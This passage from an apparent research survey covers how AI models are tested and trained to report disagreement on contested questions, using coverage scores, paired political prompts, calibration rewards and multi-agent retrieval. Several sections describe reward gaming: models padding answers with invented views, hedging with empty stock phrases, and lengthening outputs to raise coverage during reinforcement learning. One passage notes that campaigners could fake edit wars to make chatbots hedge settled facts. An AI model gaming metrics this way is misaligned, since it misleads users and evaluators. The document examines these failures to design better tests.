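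coverage = viewpoints represented / all viewpoints in the window

In one study, 1,208 people who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party each answered three of 60 questions in their own words. They also rated how well eight models' responses represented their view, from 1 to 5, and voted on other people's statements. A program grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A response covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating of it was at least 4.

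The gun control question had six viewpoints. A response that covered only the demand for stricter laws, held by 61 per cent of people, and a mixed position, held by 5 per cent, would have a coverage score of 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by the share of people who held it would raise the score to 0.66.

The models averaged 0.39 on coverage and 0.48 on weighted coverage. A hypothetical response that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.52, and seven of the eight models fell below that. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups vary more, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. In small groups, one person's rating can determine whether a response covers the group's view, because about 60 people answered each question and a group with 5 per cent of them has only about three people.

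Coverage and apparent neutrality are different, since a vague centrist answer can seem neutral to readers without representing anybody. On 15 political questions, models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted to a separate set of human judges (a correlation of −0.41). But the comparison included only seven models, so a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

For a contested source, the main drawback of this approach is that it admits to the window any answer "with which significant swaths of the population would agree", so a popular error qualifies. This standard suits questions about gun control better than questions about vaccine safety. On a scientific question, a developer could count specialists' views instead of the public's and weight each view by its support among them. Even then, coverage measures only whether a view appears, so an answer that gave the 61 per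 cent view and the 5 per cent view equal space would score the same as one that gave them space in proportion to their support.

Coverage also rewards padding. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a system can seem more pluralistic by adding views that nobody supports, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) warns that longer texts could inflate the score. If there are five supported views, an answer that gives four of them has a coverage of 0.8. An answer that gives all five and adds five invented ones has a coverage of 1.0, but only half the views it lists are supported. A test should therefore report both coverage and the share of listed views that are supported.

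In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) add a check for repetition that divides the number of distinct views by the number listed. Their matching software often matched several sentences to the same view because the sentences shared words with the question, so they masked those words and let each view match only one sentence. This stops an answer from gaining marks by rephrasing one opinion, but an answer can still gain marks by inventing a new one.

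The user's opinion can also affect coverage. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, when the prompt revealed what the user believed, models covered fewer of the claims people had made in real discussions. A test that uses only neutral questions would miss this effect.

### Paired prompts and the companies' own tests

Paired prompts, which the US Energy Department asks for in its contract clause, make the same request from opposite political sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might be for an argument supporting the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for an argument supporting the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two responses were equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

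| Model | Even-handed (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 |
| Grok 4 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 |

The test also recorded how often a response acknowledged the other side. Claude Opus 4.1 did so most often, in 46 per cent of responses, and Sonnet 4.5 in 35 per cent. Llama 4 refused 9 per cent of requests, more than any other model.

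The ranking isn't quite a fair comparison, because Anthropic ran the Claude models with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic says that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may partly come from the setup.

Equal treatment is also the wrong target when the evidence is unequal. A model that wrote equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would look even-handed while misrepresenting the evidence. Paired prompts work best on questions of value, or where the evidence is about equally strong on each side.

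OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, with five versions of a question on each of 100 topics, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 thinking graded the responses for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- giving political opinions as the model's own
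- covering one side more than another
- refusing to answer without good reason

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, while the two GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Bias appeared mainly on charged prompts, and strongly liberal prompts had the largest effect.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1 per cent of responses were political, an overall rate of 0.01 per cent could mean that one political response in a hundred was biased.

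OpenAI left web search out of the test, so it didn't test how a chatbot chooses between rival sources. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how ChatGPT would handle a search that returned both "Gaza genocide" and an Israeli government statement.

Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, performed similarly to its earlier models on prompts related to bias and integrity. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published that September, again includes an evaluation of political even-handedness.

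### Brier score and calibration error

None of these tests shows whether a model's confidence is justified. When the truth is known, two standard measures do. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability *p* that a model gave each claim and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect Brier score is zero, and a model that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. On average, a model scores best by reporting the probability it actually assigns, so overstating or understating its confidence doesn't help.

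To find the calibration error, a researcher sorts the claims into groups by stated confidence. For each group *b*, the researcher takes the gap between average confidence and the share of claims that were true, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) × |share trueᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Suppose a chatbot makes 20 claims. It gives ten of them a probability of 90 per cent, and seven of those are true. It gives the other ten a probability of 60 per cent, and six of those are true.

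| Stated confidence | True | False | Sum of squared differences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.5 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 6 | 4 | 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.4 | 0 |

The Brier score is 4.9/20 = 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 the chatbot would get by answering 50 per cent every time. The calibration error is half of 0.20, or 0.10. The chatbot's confidence is about right except when it sounds sure, when it is too high.

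A model can have a low calibration error without being useful. Thirteen of the 20 claims were true, so a chatbot that gave every claim 65 per cent would have a calibration error of zero, but it would never help a reader tell a strong claim from a weak one. The Brier score rewards telling them apart. If the 20 claims had been ten obvious truths and ten obvious falsehoods, a chatbot that answered 50 per cent throughout would again have a calibration error of zero, but its Brier score would be 0.25. A chatbot that recognised which claims were true could get close to zero on both measures.

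Chatbots usually write "probably" or "almost certainly" instead of a number. A researcher can still check calibration by collecting the claims a model calls "probable" and counting how many were true, provided readers roughly agree on what the word means.

### When nobody knows the answer

Contested questions often have no agreed outcome to put into the formulas. Researchers can use a substitute, but each one tests something narrower than truth.

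Expert opinion is the most readily available benchmark. In the survey on the origin of COVID-19, specialists gave a natural origin an average probability of 77 per cent. Suppose a chatbot puts the probability at 60 per cent. If the virus came from nature, the chatbot's Brier score for that claim is 0.16 and the specialists' is 0.05. If it came from a laboratory, the chatbot's is 0.36 and the specialists' is 0.59. Until the origin is known, the 17-point gap shows only that the chatbot disagrees with the specialists.

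Claims about expert opinion are easier to score because evaluators can check them against surveys. If a chatbot says that about half of philosophers accept compatibilism and a survey found 59 per cent, its estimate is about nine points too low, whether or not compatibilism is true. A test could score these claims separately from the model's own judgments.

Some disputes end, so a researcher can save a model's answers and score them later. For example, trials published in 2017 overturned a 2015 review on the hole-in-the-heart question. A model that had given a benefit a probability of 50 per cent before those trials would have had a Brier score of 0.25. A model that followed the review and gave it 10 per cent would have had a worse score of 0.81.

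The model must not know the outcome from training or be able to look it up, so old questions are of little use for testing new models. Disputes that end also aren't typical of contested questions.

A model's consistency can be checked without knowing the right answer. If a chatbot gives a 70 per cent probability that a dam belongs to country A, and in another conversation gives 55 per cent that it belongs to B, the figures add up to 125. They should add up to no more than 100, because the dam can't belong wholly to both, so at least one figure is too high by 12.5 points or more. Consistency can also be checked across paraphrases of a question, or between French and German versions of it. A consistent model might still be badly wrong, for example if it always gave A 95 per cent.

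### Models as judges

Nearly all of these tests use one language model to mark another's answers, because human marking is slow and expensive. The scores therefore depend partly on how the marking model grades, as they did when Khatri and colleagues repeated the CONFLICTS test with a more lenient marker.

Some model judges agree well with people. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how each participant would rate a response, and its scores ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human ratings (a correlation of 0.88). But the judge had seen the participant's own written view and their ratings of other responses to the same question, so using it this way on a new question would require collecting human ratings first. For NatConfQA, the correlation between the model judge and a human judge was above 0.62, which is good enough to compare groups of models but still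 allows large errors on a single response.

In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time. These figures overstate the graders' reliability, because most pairs passed. If two graders each passed 90 per cent of pairs at random, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of them. Agreement between models also can't rule out a bias that they share.

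According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two judges differed because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response said only that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives. Claude failed such pairs because that response hadn't done what the user asked. The difference affected Llama 4 most, so its low score depends partly on which model graded it.

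Model judges also have trouble interpreting writing about disagreement. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that leading models overestimated how many distinct viewpoints a text contained and misread concessions. The sentence "Although the treaty favours A, B has the better claim" supports B, but a judge that misread the concession might count it for A. A judge that overcounts viewpoints would also credit an answer with views it never mentioned.

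### Answers that score well by saying little

Suppose a chatbot answers every hard question with "This is a complex issue, and people hold a range of views." No document contradicts that sentence, so it gets the best possible ConflictScore, zero. The chatbot also treats both sides of a paired prompt identically. The answer can't hurt the chatbot's calibration, because it makes no claim that could turn out to be false.

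A stock hedge scores poorly on coverage and answer recall because it contains nobody's view and none of the listed answers. Reporting both measures alongside ConflictScore would make stock hedging much less rewarding. Including many questions that have no real dispute, as NatConfQA does, and penalizing doubt that the documents don't justify would have the same effect.

The marker could check for particular facts to catch answers that give each side a sentence but leave out how much support it has. For the dam question, the marker would check whether the answer names the treaty, says what most boundary lawyers think and mentions that no court has ruled. A program or a person can check facts like these more reliably than they can judge overall balance, but someone who knows the subject has to write the list for each question.

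Developers can test the judge in the same way, by giving it a stock hedge, a one-sided answer and a well-weighted answer to the same question, all about the same length, and checking whether it ranks the well-weighted one first. If it ranks the hedge first, a model trained on its rankings will learn to hedge.

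## Prompting and training models to report disagreement

The easiest way to make a chatbot report a disagreement is to instruct it to. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) tested such instructions on Romanian history, which Wikipedia's language editions describe differently.

### Asking for the disagreement

The first case studied was the Battle of Posada, which Wallachia (now part of Romania) fought against Hungary in 1330. The Romanian, Hungarian and English articles contained 119 different citations, and only 2 appeared in more than one edition. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then sorted the citations by whose version of events they supported.

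| Edition | Supports the Romanian version (%) | Supports the Hungarian version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 91.1 | 2.2 |
| Hungarian | 23.1 | 25.0 |
| English | 31.8 | 0 |

Two people who checked a large share of these labels mostly agreed with them, although Creanga and colleagues admit that the checkers may share the national views they were judging. Part of the separation comes from language, since Romanian editors cite historians who write in Romanian. The study didn't compare these results with an undisputed event, so we can't tell how much of the separation comes from the dispute. Either way, a chatbot that reads one edition will see few of the other side's sources, and it can't report a view it hasn't found, even if instructed to.

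The researchers tested the prompts on the Night Attack of 1462, when Vlad the Impaler raided the camp of the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II. A model extracted claims from the Romanian and Turkish articles and paired those that conflicted, for example that the raid was a victory and that it was a failed assassination. It then wrote a summary under each of four instructions, and a separate copy of a model scored the summaries from 0 to 1.

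| Instruction | Neutrality | Preserves the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report that both sides could accept | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict, say which source claims what, and don't resolve it | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the plain request, the model tried to settle the dispute and often adopted one side's version. The other three instructions worked much better, but the test covered only one event, so the differences between them mean little. The last instruction's perfect score is also partly circular, because Creanga and colleagues define a neutral summary as one that attributes the rival claims and endorses neither, which is nearly what that instruction requested. They report no human ratings of the summaries.

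Telling the model not to resolve the dispute works for the question of whether the raid succeeded, but it would do harm if one article contained a misprint or a discredited theory. The researchers themselves warn of false balance in such cases. If one source puts casualties at 15,000 and another at 1,500, they want the model to report the discrepancy, not an average. A good answer would also include which figure most historians accept, but the instruction doesn't require that.

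Asking a model for neutrality can make its answers vaguer as well as more neutral. In *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) asked PaLM 2, an older Google model, 890 questions about American controversies. When the model was told to represent all significant views fairly and proportionately, the share of neutral answers rose from 40 to 81 per cent. But the share with supporting details fell from 56 to 37 per cent, and the share that oversimplified the issue rose from 37 to 58 per cent.

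Some interventions are more targeted. Liu and colleagues used ConflictScore to build feedback that shows a model the conflicts in its first answer, but their prompt then asked the model to choose one answer rather than report both. Assefa and Cho tried disclosure steering, which acts on the model's internal activity instead of its instructions.

### One agent per document

A model that reads ten pages in one prompt can overlook a view that only one of them contains. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, therefore give each page to a separate copy of the model, called an agent. Their system, MADAM-RAG, works like this:

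1. Each agent reads the question and its own document, and writes an answer.
2. Another copy of the model, the aggregator, reads these answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each agent reads the combined answer and either keeps or revises its own.
4. The system repeats the second and third steps until no agent changes its answer, for at most three rounds.

Suppose a user asks a model when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963, another 1956, and a third 1998. The first is about the basketball player, the second is about a professor with the same name, and the researchers put a false date in the third. A good answer gives the first two dates, says which man each belongs to, and leaves out 1998.

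RAMDocs is a dataset of 500 such questions. A typical question has about two valid answers and comes with five or six documents, one or two of which are false or irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it gives every valid answer and no false one. The table also shows results on FaithEval, an older test in which each question has one right answer and some documents contradict it.

| Model | RAMDocs, single prompt (%) | RAMDocs, agents (%) | FaithEval, single prompt (%) | FaithEval, agents (%) |
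|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6 | 34.4 | 27.3 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6 | 26.4 | 38.5 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.0 | 28.0 | 21.0 | 38.5 |

The agents were much better at rejecting false documents when there was one right answer than at separating several right answers from false ones. Llama's gain on RAMDocs was nine questions out of 500. With five or six documents and three rounds, the system calls the model about 20 times instead of once. Every method got worse as the researchers added more false documents.

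Giving each document its own agent protects views with little support. When one document supported one valid answer and up to three supported the other, the single-prompt method's score dropped by as much as 8 per cent, and MADAM-RAG's dropped less. However, a fringe page also gets an agent to argue for it, and MADAM-RAG has no rule for weighing that page against the rest.

RAMDocs is also an imperfect test of disputes, because its valid answers are about different people or things that share a name, so they can all be true. If one agent read that the disputed dam belongs to country A and another read that it belongs to country B, the aggregator would have to decide whether to report both claims or discard one as misinformation. RAMDocs doesn't measure how well the aggregator would make that decision.

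*MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether law school is worth it. The system first plans a few topics, perhaps cost and job prospects. For each topic, a moderator model picks the relevant documents and writes a question tailored to each one. A "speaker" model then answers each question from its document alone and lists the document's facts in favour of yes and of no. The system collects these facts in an outline and writes a summary from it.

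The MoDS paper compared its method with a single prompt on 183 questions from Debatepedia, a website that collects arguments, with about ten documents per question. Both methods used GPT-4 and wrote three paragraphs of about three sentences each. MoDS cited 87 per cent of the documents, and the single prompt cited 59 per cent. A typical paragraph cited 61 per cent of the documents with MoDS and 28 per cent with the single prompt. On a five-point scale, readers rated the MoDS summaries 4.03 for balance and the single prompt's 3.55. They rated the two almost equally for readability.

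The trouble is what MoDS counts as balance. Let *y* be the share of a summary's cited documents that favour yes. The main measure is how far this departs from an equal split:

imbalance = *y* ln(2*y*) + (1 − *y*) ln(2(1 − *y*))

Suppose nine documents support a yes answer and one supports no. A summary that cites all ten has an imbalance of 0.37, while one that cites a single document from each side scores a perfect zero. The first summary would do better on a second measure, which compares the cited documents with the mix in the search results. Balepur and colleagues consider the equal split more important, so they restrict the task to questions whose two answers are equally valid and exclude ones like "Is the earth flat?" A chatbot would have to make that distinction before using MoDS, and would produce false balance whenever it got it wrong.

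### Training on neutral answers

Instructions and agents leave the model itself unchanged, but Hoffmann and colleagues also trained PaLM 2 to write neutral answers, using only 300 examples. Four writers in Brazil, France and the United States answered questions on 89 topics, such as the drinking age and the death penalty, and made some answers deliberately one-sided. Three to five people rated each answer's neutrality from 0 to 5, and 132 answers scored at least 4.

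The researchers first fine-tuned the model on those 132 good answers, which means that they trained it further to reproduce them. The usual loss for this is

loss = −Σ log *p*(*w*ₜ | question, *w*₁ … *w*ₜ₋₁)

where *w*ₜ is the next token in the human answer. The loss falls as the model gives higher probability to what the person wrote.

They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. The scores came from a reward model, a second model they had trained on all 300 examples to estimate how neutral people would find an answer. The one-sided answers gave the reward model examples of what to score low. Both stages changed only a small set of added weights, which reduces the risk of memorising so few examples.

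The table shows results on the 890 questions when the prompt also included the instruction to be neutral.

| Training | Neutral (%) | Supporting details (%) | Oversimplified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 36.9 | 58.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 96.9 | 58.3 | 31.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 99.0 | 84.9 | 8.3 |

Scores were about as high on 30 topics that the training examples didn't cover. Fine-tuning accounted for most of the gain in neutrality, while reinforcement learning did more to make the answers specific. Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning reached only 83.6 per cent for neutrality.

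Gemini 1.5 graded all these answers. Its neutrality labels matched the human ones for 95 per cent of the 300 examples, but it checked whether answers included details, not whether the details were true. The model trained with reinforcement learning wrote that the US Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that partisan gerrymandering is not unconstitutional. The court had ruled that federal courts can't decide such claims. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their models still make things up, and a reader may trust an invented detail more in an answer that sounds impartial.

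The training can also override what the user wants. When a test question asked for arguments against online anonymity, the fine-tuned model added arguments in its favour. That counts as neutral in this study, but it would annoy someone preparing for one side of a debate.

The larger gap is in how evidence and moral positions are weighted. The writers followed Wikipedia's policy with one deliberate exception. They could present peer-reviewed studies on equal terms with widespread moral positions, because they wanted people on each side to feel understood. But the drinking age debate depends partly on how alcohol affects young people, and the studies should count for more on that question.

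The researchers left out topics with a scientific consensus, so their results don't show whether the trained model would start to treat settled facts as debatable. A developer could guard against this by including settled questions with plain answers in the training data. The writers took one to two hours to draft three neutral answers, so at that rate a hundred examples would take one person roughly a week or two.

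### Training a model to analyse its documents

Another approach is to train the model to work out why its documents disagree before it answers. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) train a model to first note whether each document supports an answer. The model then assigns the disagreement to one of the five types that Cattan and colleagues defined, such as outdated information or conflicting opinions. Finally, it answers with citations or says the evidence is insufficient.

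They fine-tuned four models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, on 862 examples of such analyses. They applied the ordinary fine-tuning loss to the analysis as well as the answer. A panel of language models had labelled the documents, and people reviewed the conflict types.

On 736 new questions, the models improved most clearly at declining to answer when the documents were inadequate. A score that combines missed and unnecessary refusals, where 1 is perfect, rose from at most 0.43 to at least 0.83. The models improved much less at reporting disagreement in the right form. With a short prompt, their scores for this rose from 0.73–0.75 to 0.77–0.81, and with a long prompt one of the four models got slightly worse. These small gains are uncertain because the automated markers agreed only moderately with people on this score (0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The gains are roughly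 similar to the modest improvement in QACC, where researchers trained a model on one-sentence explanations.

Training did make the models less dependent on their instructions. When Mishra and colleagues cut the prompt from 1,965 words to 40, the trained models' scores hardly changed, whereas the untrained models largely stopped giving properly cited answers. But in the two models that the researchers compared, this training made the output about ten times as long as training on answers alone did. A developer can hide the analysis from users but still has to pay for it, and users still have to wait.

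### Rewarding an answer for the views it covers

Training on human preferences can remove minority views even if nobody intends it to. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* explains the arithmetic. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) considers a model that gives answers from two opposing perspectives, where every answer from one side earns at least Δ more reward than every answer from the other. After reinforcement learning,

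new odds ≥ old odds × exp(*β*Δ)

where *β* is how strongly training pursues the reward. If the two perspectives started level and *β*Δ is 3, the favoured one ends up at least 20 times as likely, or about 95 per cent of answers. At 6, it is 400 times as likely. A slight but consistent preference among raters can thus become near unanimity in the model.

The paper's remedy is a constraint that keeps the frequency of each perspective close to a chosen target. This restores variety across answers, but each user still sees only one answer and may not learn that there is a dispute.

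The reward that Fu and colleagues use applies to the views within a single answer. It has three parts:

- up to 1.5 points for coverage, the share of a reference list of views that the answer includes
- up to 0.3 points for uniqueness, the share of the answer's views that don't repeat each other
- up to 0.2 points for following a set format

The reference lists come from a collection of views that a language model wrote and people reviewed. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 16,000 sample answers, then applied reinforcement learning on 12,000 situations. Their measure of how well answers matched the reference views rose from 27.3 to 47.2 for Qwen3-8B, even though only the untrained model was asked for several perspectives. GPT-5.4, when also asked for several perspectives, scored 39.2. But this test came from the same collection as the training data. On questions adapted from the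 benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained model, 0.441 to 0.428.

During training, a 3-billion-parameter model's answers kept getting longer, because padding could increase coverage, until uniqueness points were added to the reward. The reward doesn't reflect how many people or experts hold a view, so a model trained this way learns to disclose views without weighting them. Multiplying each view's points by its support would make the major views more valuable to include. The reward would still need separate points for stating that support correctly, so that the model tells the reader which views are the major ones.

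### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning on factual questions gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. A model loses nothing by guessing, and it has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state its confidence *q* as well, and subtract a Brier penalty:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A confident right answer scores nearly 1, and a confident wrong one scores nearly −1.

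It may seem that a model could do well by giving answers it knows are wrong, with a confidence of zero. The average reward shows why it can't. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*, and it is then *p*(1 − *p*). The average reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

This increases with *p*, so the model does best by choosing its most probable answer and reporting its true confidence. At *p* = 0.6, reporting 60 per cent confidence earns 0.36 on average, while claiming 90 per cent earns 0.27. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns zero.

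Some penalties for miscalibration lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has an even chance of being right, reported with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would score higher, at 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table compares their reward with the ordinary reward on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets.

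| | Accuracy, same kind (%) | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, other datasets (%) | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the penalty almost eliminated miscalibration with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar ones, it halved the error that ordinary training left, but the model's stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this type of reward by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

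The method needs an answer key, which contested questions often lack. If a developer used a key that always assigned the dam to country A, the model would learn to answer A with near certainty. If 70 per cent of the keys assigned it to A, the model would learn to answer 70 per cent, however strong or weak A's case was. The reward is safer to use on claims that someone can check, such as "Most boundary lawyers favour A" or "No court has ruled".

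A single confidence figure also doesn't show what the rival answers are. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty. For a patient coughing blood, one model gave tuberculosis 40 per cent, pneumonia 30 and bronchitis 30. A contested question needs an answer in much the same form, with each possibility named and weighted.

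On a set of medical cases where several diagnoses could be correct, the score for finding correct diagnoses was 0.77, compared with 0.65 after training on single answers. But the model's first diagnosis was right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent after single-answer training. On questions with missing information and one right answer, both measures were slightly higher than after single-answer training.

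The prompt for the medical cases required three answers every time. On a settled question, a model that always gives three answers would have to invent two of them, and the reward would barely penalize them. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 5 per cent lowers the reward by 0.05²/3, or less than a thousandth of a point. A chatbot should therefore drop answers below some level of confidence before it replies, or the user may mistake an invented answer for a real position.

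### Passing on the signs of a dispute

All these methods make a model infer a dispute from the text. Wikipedia also keeps direct records of many disputes, in its edit histories, protection logs and neutrality tags. Software could collect these when it fetches an article and place a note beside the text:

> Six editors have reverted the sentence "The dam belongs to country A" 14 times in the past 90 days. The rival wording is "The dam belongs to country B." The article has a neutrality tag, and an administrator protected it on 3 May. Nobody has reverted the sentence "Country A built the dam" in the past five years.

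The note should apply to individual sentences where possible. If an article has 200 sentences and editors are fighting over four, a warning about the whole article could lead the model to hedge the other 196. The note should also include the rival wording, because the model can infer from a count of reverts that people disagree, but not what they disagree about. Developers could add similar notes to articles in the training data, so that the model learns which sentences are disputed as it learns their content.

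None of the studies in this section gave a model revert counts, protection records or dispute tags. The nearest evidence comes from Mishra and colleagues, who told models the correct type of conflict along with the documents. With this label, their trained models handled disagreement slightly better, by 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in the untrained models the share of claims with proper support and citations fell by 0.238. Extra information about a dispute can evidently distract a model that hasn't learned to use it. Cattan and colleagues had found a much larger benefit from the same kind of label, but that label identifies why sources disagree, which a revert count doesn't do.

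The signals can also mislead. Editors fight over global warming and evolution, so a model that hedged whatever they revert would report settled science as disputed. Campaigners could exploit this by repeatedly reverting a sound sentence until chatbots hedged it. Counting only mutual reverts between experienced editors, as the controversy score *M* in effect does, would make that harder. A lack of reverts proves little if the page is protected. A chatbot should therefore treat the note as a reason to search for the other side's sources, and decide what to write based on those sources.

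A developer could test this by giving a model the same articles with no note, with an accurate note, and with the rival wording but no counts. The test should measure how often the model discloses real disputes and whether it correctly describes the support for each side. It should also include false notes, such as one reporting invented reverts over the boiling point of water, to see whether the model hedges an undisputed fact.
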